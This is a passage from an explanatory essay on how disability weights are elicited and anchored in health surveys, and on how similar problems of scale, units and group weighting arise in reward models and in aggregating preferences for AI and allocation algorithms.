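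The three answers all give 0.25, but they mean different things. A person trade-off measures the rate at which someone would trade benefits to some people for benefits to others. Someone who thinks saving lives should come first might ask for 20,000 prevented cases instead of 4,000, and the weight would fall to 0.05 even if they considered the illness just as bad.

A time trade-off gives the share of remaining life that someone would give up for full health. Suppose a person has ten years left and cares half as much about the last 2.5 as about the others. Giving up those years is then a smaller sacrifice, so a condition that takes away only 14% of each year's value gets a weight of 0.25.

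A standard gamble measures the greatest risk of death that someone would accept for a cure. If a person would accept a 20% chance of dying, the condition is more than 20% as bad as death for that person (Kaufman 2014, *Disability Weights*). But people are bad at thinking about such probabilities, and a cautious person may refuse a treatment that a bolder person with the same condition would accept. Arrow and Rawls raised a similar objection to Harsanyi's use of lotteries.

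### How well do countries agree?

The comparisons in the 2010 study gave similar results in very different places. Salomon and colleagues fitted separate scores for each survey and correlated them with the scores from all the surveys combined. The correlations were at least 0.9 everywhere except Bangladesh, where the answers were the noisiest and the correlation was 0.75. These correlations are slightly inflated because the combined scores include each survey's own answers. The scores from Tanzania, where 35% of respondents had no schooling, had a correlation of 0.89 with those from the online survey, where 93% had higher education. The researchers concluded that many judgments about health reflect "common values".

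Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, repeated the online survey in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. They chose respondents to match each country's adults up to age 65 by age, sex and education. Each country's scores correlated with the combined scores at 0.94 to 0.98. When people saw the same pair again later in the survey, they made the same choice about three-quarters of the time.

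The questions that asked people to choose between preventing illness and preventing deaths worked much less well. If everyone gave a condition a weight of 0.3, nobody would choose to prevent 3,000 cases over 1,000 deaths, and everyone would choose to prevent 5,000 cases. But when the number of cases rose from 1,500 to 10,000, the share of people choosing to prevent the illness rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated. The answers also varied little with the severity of the illness. Haagsma and colleagues suggest that many people answered at random, and doubt that these questions suit online surveys of the general public.

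The questions about death gave usable answers only in the 2010 study, whose online sample was less representative than the European panels. Its respondents had volunteered after seeing the survey in places such as scientific journals and professional networks, and they were probably more educated and more interested in the subject than the panels were.

### Four scales from one country

Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, tested how much the scaling method matters. They surveyed 2,728 people in person and 3,188 online, and calculated weights in four ways. The first used only paired comparisons, but included "full health" and "being dead" among the states. The second combined comparisons with a person trade-off. The third used ratings from 0 to 100, and the fourth a standard gamble.

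| Health state | GBD 2010 | Comparisons only | With person trade-off | Ratings | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild acute infection | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.232 | 0.221 | 0.208 |
| Blindness | 0.195 | 0.708 | 0.371 | 0.647 | 0.464 |
| Untreated spinal cord injury at the neck | 0.673 | 0.912 | 0.421 | 0.696 | 0.575 |
| No problems in any of five areas of health | – | 0.116 | 0.238 | 0.162 | 0.096 |
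| Correlation with GBD 2010 weights | – | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The second method correlated best with the GBD weights, by a small margin, but it put every health state between 0.23 and 0.42. An untreated spinal cord injury at the neck is about 135 times as bad as a mild infection under the GBD weights, but less than twice as bad under the second Korean method. A health ministry that used the Korean weights would spend far more on mild infections than one that used the GBD weights.

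The next-to-last row is a useful check because a state without any problems should have a weight close to 0. None of the methods produced one. Taken literally, the standard gamble result means that people would accept a 10% risk of immediate death to cure a condition with no symptoms. The gamble also changed the risk in steps of 5 percentage points, which is too coarse for mild conditions, since about a quarter of the 2010 GBD weights are below 0.05.

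Ock and colleagues preferred the first method because it was simple and spread the states most evenly over the scale. It appears to avoid questions about trade-offs, but its comparisons give little information about how far full health is from even a slight illness, because nearly everyone should agree on which is healthier. The researchers got a finite scale by converting the probit scores into probabilities of being chosen, then rescaling these so that full health was at 0 and death at 1. The resulting weights depend on how often people would choose each state as healthier, so they don't measure how many years of life anyone would give up to avoid it.

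### Why a high correlation doesn't show equal values

A correlation doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit, which the questions about death are supposed to set. Kaufman imagines that people in Indonesia consider the worst disabilities only 10% as bad as death, while people in Peru consider them 90% as bad. The two countries' comparison scores could still correlate perfectly. The household surveys in the 2010 study can't rule this out, because they included no questions about trade-offs with death. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether people in different countries would make similar trade-offs.

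The GBD 2013 weights correlate at 0.992 with those from 2010. This correlation is even less informative, because the later analysis included all the comparisons from the earlier one and used the same answers about death. The weight for a recently broken hand still fell from 0.025 to 0.010, which cuts the estimated burden of each case by 60% but hardly affects a correlation across 185 health states.

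Salomon and colleagues also tested in 2015 whether the severity of a state depends on how long it lasts. They asked some respondents to imagine that both people's problems would last a week, and others to imagine that they would last a lifetime. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98. This supports using one weight for short and long illnesses, but respondents could also have ignored the duration because it was always the same for both people in a pair.

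### Anchoring new answers to old weights

Haagsma and colleagues rejected their own data on trade-offs with death and used the 2010 GBD weights to set the scale. They fitted a smooth curve between their comparison scores and the log-odds of the GBD weights for the 172 health states included in both studies, then used the curve to convert their scores into European weights. For 82% of these states, the European weight fell within the GBD study's uncertainty interval.

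This result can't show that Europeans agree with the GBD about how bad illness is compared with death. If Europeans considered every illness half as bad, compared with death, as the GBD weights imply, they would still give the same answers about which person is healthier, and the curve would still place those answers at the level of the GBD weights. The study can only detect conditions that are out of line with the others. Haagsma and colleagues state that their study provides no new information about trades between illness and death.

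*Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) used the same approach with 3,994 Dutch adults, 210 health states and the 2013 GBD weights. Scores from groups that differed in age, sex, education or chronic illness correlated above 0.95 with each other. The Dutch and European weights had a rank correlation of 0.94, but 54% of the Dutch weights fell outside the European uncertainty intervals.

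That seems to conflict with the 82% agreement between Europe and the GBD, but the GBD intervals are much wider. For example, the interval for terminal illness without medication runs from 0.36 to 0.68 in the 2010 GBD study and from 0.52 to 0.65 in the European one. Haagsma and Charalampous conclude that Dutch preferences differ from those in other European countries. National preferences are only one possible explanation, though, because about a quarter of the European respondents were Dutch, and the new study revised some descriptions and used a different set of weights as its anchor.

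Because of anchoring, the Dutch weights depend on the 2013 GBD weights, which depend on the answers about death in the 2010 online survey. According to Kaufman, about 4,000 people answered those questions. More than 60,000 people supplied the comparisons for the 2013 weights, but the unrepresentative group of 4,000 determined how much illness counts relative to death. Santomauro and colleagues' estimates for autism still rely on their answers.

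### The Cape Town survey

*Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) found much less agreement. The researchers used the GBD survey software to interview 677 people in Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town, about 51 health states. The resulting weights correlated at only 0.44 with the GBD weights. Ear pain was among the five worst conditions, with a weight of 0.486, while the GBD studies put it below 0.02. Severe intellectual disability had the lowest weight.

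Neethling and colleagues had planned to set the scale with a time trade-off, in which each person answered only one question, but its results ran in the opposite direction to the comparisons. A treated spinal cord injury at the neck was the worst of ten conditions in the time trade-off, with a weight of 0.70, but ranked 30th of 51 in the comparisons. An untreated leg amputation was the third-worst condition in the comparisons but had a weight of only 0.05 in the time trade-off. Like the European team, the researchers used the GBD weights as the anchor instead.

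The results suggest that people in Lavender Hill may value physical mobility more than cognitive ability, which would be reasonable in a place where many people live in poverty. But the comparisons also ranked blindness as less severe than moderately impaired vision, and moderate dementia as less severe than mild dementia. Some respondents may not have understood the descriptions, which were in English, although many residents speak Afrikaans at home. The survey didn't repeat any comparisons, so we can't tell from its results whether respondents had different values or were confused.

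### Nord's criticism

Erik Nord had already questioned the claim of common values in *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010* (2013). He argues that the weights lack a clear meaning and that the study overstates agreement between countries. He also objects to how the researchers described some conditions and turned ordinal comparisons into weights.

His first objection concerns the word "healthier". A blind person or a wheelchair user may not be ill in the everyday sense, and someone who has died isn't ill either. If respondents take the question to be about illness, they will underrate physical disabilities compared with conditions such as back pain. Some of the results fit this explanation. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 in the previous set to 0.20 in 2010, and the weight for infertility fell from 0.18 to about 0.01. Profound intellectual disability got 0.16, less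 than half the weight of chronic back pain.

Salomon and colleagues deliberately asked about health rather than welfare. Welfare depends on things like income, insurance and family support, so they expected judgments about health to vary less between countries. They accept that this choice may partly explain the lower weight for blindness. Haagsma and colleagues, a group that includes Salomon and Vos, also accept that the question may be biased if people don't associate some conditions with "being ill". Another explanation they offer is that the short descriptions leave out the name of the disease.

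Asking who is "healthier" might be the wrong question even if everyone understood the word the same way. A commenter on Kaufman's post, who had been involved in the 2010 project, argues that priorities should depend on how much worse a condition makes someone's life. Infertility may hardly affect how healthy a person seems but still cause great unhappiness.

In response to criticism of the descriptions, Salomon and colleagues revised 30 of them for the 2013 weights. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 after they added that it makes it hard to communicate and relate to other people. The weight for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 when the description mentioned incontinence. These corrections show how fragile the weights are, since a few words increased the estimated burden of each condition more than sixfold.

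Nord objects that the researchers neither validated the conversion nor explained it well enough for readers to judge it. The 2015 paper explains why disagreement about two states should indicate that they are close, but not why equal gaps in the scores should mean equal losses of health. The questions about death provide some independent evidence because they connect the scores to explicit trades, but they cover only 30 states and none of the mildest.

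The European study added evidence that people in different countries rank health states similarly. Nord's criticism still holds for the weights themselves, because no study in this series has successfully measured how representative samples from several countries trade off illness against death.

The weights can still be useful. The same commenter estimates that they add an error of less than a factor of two, while the cost-effectiveness of health programs often differs by a factor of 100 or more. This error estimate may hold for many choices, but the revised weight for hearing loss shows that errors for single conditions can be much larger.

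### What reward models lack

A reward model's scores are like the stiff knee's score of 1 before it was related to lost years of life. Developers fit the scale to a large set of paired comparisons, but they have no answers that tie it to anything outside the scale. A response score of 3.1 therefore can't be translated into a statement like "four years with a stiff knee are as bad as one lost year of life."

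The comparisons used to train reward models are also less connected. Survey designers can pair any two health states, so a chain of comparisons links back pain to depression through deafness. Reward model raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so anchoring one prompt's scores would not anchor the scores for other prompts.

Developers could adapt the person trade-off by asking raters, for example, how many spelling errors a language model would have to correct to do as much good as correcting one piece of dangerous medical advice. If raters settled on 4,000, correcting the advice would count 4,000 times as much as correcting one spelling error on any scale the developers then built. Whitfill and Slocum's payments come closest to this, since people also use them to say how much improvements to different prompts are worth.

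The health surveys suggest that such questions are harder to answer than to write. A developer would need to check, as the European team did, that raters' answers change when the numbers change, and to ask the same questions in every population the scale is meant to cover. It would also help to include two responses that differ only invisibly, such as by an extra space at the end. If raters put a substantial value on that difference, as the Korean respondents did on curing a condition with no problems, the scale's zero is wrong.

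## How are weights for competing goals and groups elicited and combined?

Even with a well-anchored scale for each goal, a developer has to decide how much safety counts against helpfulness, which takes a weight on goals. The developer also has to decide how much each person or group counts, which takes a weight on people. A simple pooling formula contains both:

$$V(y)=\sum_i v_i\sum_k w_{ik}\,s_k(y)$$

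Here $s_k(y)$ is response $y$'s score on goal $k$, $w_{ik}$ is the weight that person $i$ puts on that goal, and $v_i$ is the weight that the developer puts on that person. Suppose one rater puts 80% of the weight on safety and another puts 40%. If the developer weights them equally, safety gets 60% of the combined weight. If the developer gives the first rater three times the weight of the second, safety gets 70%, even though the raters' own weights haven't changed.

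### A weight needs a unit

Suppose a developer scores helpfulness from 0 to 4 and safety from 0 to 1, and gives each a weight of 50%. Response A scores 3.5 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while response B scores 2.5 and 0.9. A leads by 1 point on helpfulness and B leads by 0.7 points on safety, so A wins. If the developer records the same safety judgments on a scale from 0 to 10, B's lead becomes 7 points and B wins, even though the weights are still 50% each.

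To keep the original decision, the developer would have to divide the weight on safety by 10. The decision depends on the exchange rate, meaning how many points of safety make up for the loss of one point of helpfulness. We can't work out that rate from "safety counts for half" without knowing what a point of safety is.

### Asking how important a goal is

The simplest way to get weights is to ask people to rate each goal's importance, say from 1 to 10. If someone gives safety 9 and helpfulness 6, the developer can convert the ratings to weights of 60% and 40%. But the person may have been thinking about bomb-making instructions, while the responses the developer needs to rank differ only in whether they include a caveat. Because the rating isn't tied to a specific amount of safety, how much a difference in safety counts depends on how the developer chooses to score it.

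Having people divide 100 points between the goals stops them from calling everything very important, but they are still trading points for points, not safety for helpfulness. The developer could fix this by stating what each point achieves, such as raising the safety score by 0.1 or the helpfulness score by 0.04. A person's final split is then presumably the one where the last point given to each goal adds the same value.

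The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, compares goals in pairs. A person says how much more important one goal is than another, from 1 (equally important) through 3 (moderately more) and 5 (strongly more) to 9 (extremely more). Suppose someone rates safety 3 against helpfulness, helpfulness 3 against brevity, and safety 5 against brevity. The first two answers imply that the third should be 9, so the method finds a compromise. With three goals, it multiplies each goal's three ratings (counting 1 for the comparison with itself) and takes the cube root:

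| Goal | Ratings against safety, helpfulness and brevity | Cube root of product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1, 3, 5 | 2.47 | 64% |
| Helpfulness | 1/3, 1, 3 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Brevity | 1/5, 1/3, 1 | 0.41 | 10% |

The method also measures how far the answers contradict each other, and these answers would pass its usual consistency test. But consistent answers can still lack a unit. "Moderately more important" becomes a factor of 3 only by convention, and the question doesn't specify the amounts of safety and helpfulness being compared.

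### Asking about trade-offs

Swing weighting asks about specific improvements. With helpfulness scored from 0 to 4 and safety from 0 to 10, it works like this:

1. The person imagines a response with the lowest score on both goals.
2. They choose which goal they would rather raise to its highest score. Suppose they choose safety. That improvement gets 100 points.
3. They say how valuable the other improvement is by comparison. Suppose raising helpfulness from 0 to 4 gets 50.
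4. The developer divides by the total, which gives safety a weight of 2/3 and helpfulness 1/3, and applies these weights to scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a person gives a weight of 100 to a ten-point improvement in safety and 50 to a four-point improvement in helpfulness. One point of helpfulness is then worth 1.25 points of safety. If every available response scores at least 8 out of 10 for safety, safety can improve by at most 2 points. Assuming each point of safety is worth the same, the person should now give safety a weight of 20 instead of 100, which reduces its share of the total weight from 67% to 29%. The exchange rate stays at 1.25. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjust their weights too little when the range of scores changes.

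In a choice experiment, people choose between whole options, such as a response that scores 4 for helpfulness and 6 for safety and another that scores 2 and 9. The researcher then infers the weights by fitting a model to many such choices. If a point of helpfulness raises the log-odds of being chosen by 0.5 and a point of safety raises them by 0.4, the exchange rate is again 1.25. Noisier choices would shrink both numbers but not change their ratio, as long as the noise is the same throughout. Exchange rates between goals are therefore easier to estimate than how strong one person's preferences are compared with another's.

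Swing weighting, choice experiments and the health questions about preventing illness or death all require respondents to weigh actual trade-offs. These questions are harder to answer than importance ratings, and the answers apply only to the attributes and ranges the researcher included.

### Kidney patients as tiebreakers

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors through matches computed by an algorithm. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public judgments to decide which patients the algorithm should favor when it can't match everyone.

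They first asked 100 people online which attributes a kidney policy should and should not consider. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favor and 10 against, although the question had used age as an example. The researchers kept the three most popular attributes and gave each two levels: age 30 or 70, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These levels combine into eight patient profiles. Another 289 people each judged all 28 pairs of profiles, giving 8,092 choices. The researchers pooled the choices by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, with everyone counted equally.

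The researchers used each patient's strength, $e^{r}$ in the earlier notation, as the weight. The top patient (30, light drinker, healthy) had a strength of 1 and the bottom one (70, heavy drinker, cancer in remission) had 0.0028. If these weights measured the value of saving each patient, saving one patient of the first kind would be worth as much as saving 361 of the second. Nobody in the survey had made that judgment, since every question involved one kidney and two patients. Freedman and colleagues therefore matched as many patients as possible first and used the weights only to break ties.

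The size of the weights can still matter in a tie. Suppose the algorithm can save either the top and bottom patients or two patients in between:

| Who gets a kidney | Sum of strengths | Sum of Bradley–Terry scores | Sum of evenly spaced weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top and bottom patients | 1.003 | −5.89 | 1.993 |
| The second- and third-ranked patients | 0.340 | −3.71 | 1.997 |

All three columns rank the individual patients in the same order, but the first favors the pair made up of the top and bottom patients, while the other two favor the middle pair. The top patient's strength is more than four times the runner-up's, which means that about 81% of people would choose the top patient over the runner-up. Freedman and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the top patient four times as important to save.

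The evenly spaced weights gave almost the same results as the original strengths in simulations of five years of matching. Most ties are probably between two patients for one place, in which case only the order of their weights matters. With weights, the algorithm matched the top patients nearly twice as often as the bottom ones, whereas without them it had matched about 62% of every type. Almost all of the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types.

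The researchers presented the study as a proof of concept, not a policy. Each person saw each pair only once, so the answers don't show how stable these judgments are. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a kidney survey that measures stability by showing six scenarios twice in every session. The survey also describes patients by eight attributes, including years of life gained and years on the waiting list, so a fitted model could express one in terms of the other.

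### Food donations and votes about votes

For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to charities. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest charity saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer areas may receive less food.

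The 23 participants were staff, volunteers, donors and people from recipient organizations. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose one from each pair. The recipients differed in eight factors, including travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. The researchers fitted a Thurstone model to each person's choices, defining utility as a weighted sum of the factors. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to each factor.

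These are two of the approaches described above, a choice experiment and direct scoring, applied to the same people. Among the 14 people with results for both, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of their choices on 50 new pairs, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. After participants saw how each model worked and where the two disagreed, 10 of 15 chose the fitted model to represent them. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules may bring out people's ideals, while judging cases brings out the emotions and practical constraints of the task. For many participants, the fitted models also had the advantage of being more recent.

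The researchers pooled the models by having each one rank every possible recipient and then adding up the Borda points. Borda points put every model on the same scale, whatever the units of its utilities. They also give the weights on people a definite meaning, because doubling someone's weight doubles the points they award.

Participants set those weights themselves. All but one thought that influence should depend on a person's role, and on average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the smallest share or tied them for it. The researchers then divided each group's votes equally among its members, so each person's influence depended on the group's size as well as its weight. Three staff members shared 46 votes and six donors shared 11, which gave one staff member about eight times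 the influence of one donor.

Lee and colleagues tested the result on 1,760 past donations:

| Measure | Staff decisions | Pooled models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per recipient (0 is equal, 100 is most unequal) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate of the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poor areas without making drives longer. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so much of the gain in equality came from not repeatedly choosing the same charities. The people who eat the food had no votes, and the researchers relied on staff at the recipient organizations to represent them.

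### What the Moral Machine averages mean

The Moral Machine website asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as the number of people, their age and whether they were crossing legally.

The researchers summarized each factor by its average marginal component effect, which is the difference a feature makes to the probability of being spared, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. For age the effect was 0.49, so being young rather than old raised the chance of being spared by 49 percentage points. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three clusters that differed in the size of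 several effects.

It is tempting to read such an effect as what most people want, or as how much they care, but it is neither. Suppose 60% of people decide by who is crossing legally, and spare the fitter person only if that leaves a tie. The other 40% always spare the less fit person. If legality and fitness vary independently and at random, being fit raises the chance of being spared by 25 points among the first group and lowers it by 50 points among the second. The average effect is

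$$0.6\times 25-0.4\times 50=-5$$

percentage points, although 60% of people would spare the fitter person if everything else were equal. If everyone in the scenarios crossed legally, the effect would be +10 points. The result depends on what else the designers chose to vary, as well as on people's preferences.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine doesn't let people say that a feature should be ignored. They gave 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom a simpler survey, in which about half could also choose to treat both groups equally. Among people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. In another study, they asked directly about the policy people preferred, instead of inferring it from choices between victims, and 89.9%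 preferred to allow a car that ignores personal features over one that uses them.

In a published reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that the first two options in the survey mentioned killing and the equal-treatment option did not. When Bigman and Gray changed the wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half the questions. But it stayed above 84% for gender, fitness and status, so wording can't explain the whole result. Awad and colleagues also argued that people who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices, which would have produced an effect near zero.

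Their other evidence came from 585,531 Moral Machine users who set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most still favored the young. For social status, the most common position was equal treatment, even though choices in the scenarios had favored people of high status. The sliders started at estimates based on each user's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices.

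A choice experiment can show how people trade features against each other, but not whether they consider a feature a legitimate reason for choosing. Freedman and colleagues partly avoided this problem by first asking people which features were acceptable.

### Weights inside reward models

A reward model that predicts one overall preference makes trade-offs without visible weights. If raters usually prefer a careful answer to a more complete one, the model learns to score the careful one higher. Halpern and colleagues observe that this fixes the trade-offs between competing values while obscuring how the conflict was settled. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, make the same point about machine learning in general, where the loss function acts as an implicit rule for combining preferences.

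Developers who score attributes separately have to combine the scores explicitly, most simply with fixed weights. For Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which predicts the five HelpSteer2 attributes, NVIDIA recommended weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. Each attribute is scored from 0 to 4, so one extra mark for correctness offsets about 2.2 extra marks for verbosity. Anyone can inspect that trade-off and disagree with it, which isn't possible with a single learned score.

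Equal weights are also a choice. When NVIDIA replaced its judging model's overall score with a plain average over criteria, the list of criteria determined the weights instead of the judging model. If the list contains accuracy and tone, each gets half the weight. Splitting accuracy into "correct facts" and "reliable sources" raises its share to two-thirds.

Other developers learn the weights from raters' comparisons, in effect a large choice experiment, so the weights depend on which raters and prompts are in the data. The weights can also vary by prompt. ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model, predicts 19 attributes and uses a small network that sets their weights based on the prompt, so safety can count for more in a question about explosives than in a request for a poem. The drawback is that the same improvement in helpfulness adds different amounts to the score on different prompts. That is right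 if helpfulness matters less on some prompts, but the comparisons used to fit the weights are between responses to the same prompt, so they can't show whether it does.

Some rules don let a gain on one goal make up for a loss on another. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as potentially unsafe or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Being more helpful therefore couldn't raise the score of a response below the threshold. The kidney algorithm is similar, since no patient's weight can make up for one fewer transplant.

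In *Balancing Act* (2024), a language model writes candidate reward functions for allocating a limited resource, and the system scores each one separately on every clause of the user's request. The user then selects the candidate with the highest sum, product or minimum of these scores. If one candidate scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two clauses and another scores 0.55 on both, the first has the higher sum, but the second has the higher product and minimum.

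In all these cases the developer or the system's user chooses the formula, even when raters' judgments determine the numbers in it.

### Public-input exercises

When AI companies have consulted the public, they have mostly turned the answers into written rules rather than numerical weights. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own through Polis, a website that groups people with similar voting patterns. This produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

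The researchers favored statements with support in every group by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 90% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, while 65% of both agree with a second one. The products are 0.36 and 0.42, so the second statement ranks higher. It would still rank higher if the first group had 900 members and the second had 100, even though the first statement would have 85% support overall. The measure therefore gives each group the same weight regardless of size, so each member of a small group has more influence than each member of a large one.

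Anthropic then merged similar statements, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on them. In its original method for training on principles, a language model compared two responses using one principle drawn at random. A topic with twice as many principles would come up twice as often, so merging duplicates also helped determine each topic's weight.

OpenAI described a different procedure in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank responses to contested prompts, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It drafted changes to the document based on the disagreements, then adopted some and declined or postponed others. OpenAI's staff decided how much each public judgment counted, with no formula linking a given level of public support to a change in the rules.

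### Inferring weights from past decisions

A decision-maker's past choices may reveal weights that nobody wrote down. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of officials who closed schools during the Covid-19 pandemic, helping medically vulnerable people but hurting students and parents. If we knew how each decision affected everyone, we could look for the rule for combining individual utilities (the social welfare function) that best explains the officials' choices.

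They assume that the rule is a weighted power mean:

$$M(u;w,p)=\Big(\sum_i w_i\,u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility, which must be positive, and $w_i$ is that person's weight. The weights sum to 1. The parameter $p$ controls how much the rule penalizes inequality. At $p=1$ the formula is a weighted average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes a weighted product, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity only the worst-off person counts. The three rules in *Balancing Act* are the same cases applied to goals instead of people.

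Suppose policy A gives two people utilities of 8 and 2, policy B gives both of them 4, and the two people have equal weights:

| $p$ | Policy A (8 and 2) | Policy B (4 and 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| −1 | 3.2 | 4 | B |
| Minus infinity | 2 | 4 | B |

An official who chooses B therefore has a negative $p$ if the weights are equal. But an official with $p=1$ would also choose B if the first person had less than a third of the weight. We can tell these explanations apart by offering a choice between B and a new policy that gives the first person 2 and the second 8. An official who dislikes inequality would still choose B, which gives each person 4, while one who favors the second person would choose the new policy. To separate $p$ from the weights, we need a set of decisions that varies who gains and who loses.

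Pardeshi and colleagues prove that a reasonable number of such decisions is enough. If we know the weights, the number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of people, $d$. If we have to learn the weights too, it grows with $d\log d$. Doubling a group from 18 to 36 people then multiplies the number needed by about 2.5, compared with 1.24 for known weights. If a quarter of the comparisons are wrong at random, the bound is four times as high.

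The weights still depend on the units of utility. Doubling one person's utilities has the same effect on the official's choices as multiplying that person's weight by $2^p$. This doubles the weight at $p=1$, leaves it unchanged at $p=0$, and halves it at $p=-1$, because the person now appears better off. The official's choices also depend on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every utility in the table would make an official with $p=-1$ prefer A, by 14.4 to 14. A learned $p$ therefore describes someone's attitude to inequality only if the utilities have a meaningful zero.

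Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method with the utilities that Lee and colleagues had estimated for 18 stakeholders in the food donation project. Those estimates came from models fitted to pairwise choices, which don't determine where zero lies on the utility scale. The researchers simulated the decisions by choosing a value of $p$ and random weights, then adding noise. Their algorithm tried a range of values for $p$ and fitted the weights for each. It came closer to the true weights with more data and less noise. It recovered $p$ less reliably from comparisons when $p$ was negative, where the rule gives especially strong priority to people who are badly off. The test shows that the method can find a rule of this form when one exists, but not that the nonprofit's staff, or any other real decision-maker, follows one.
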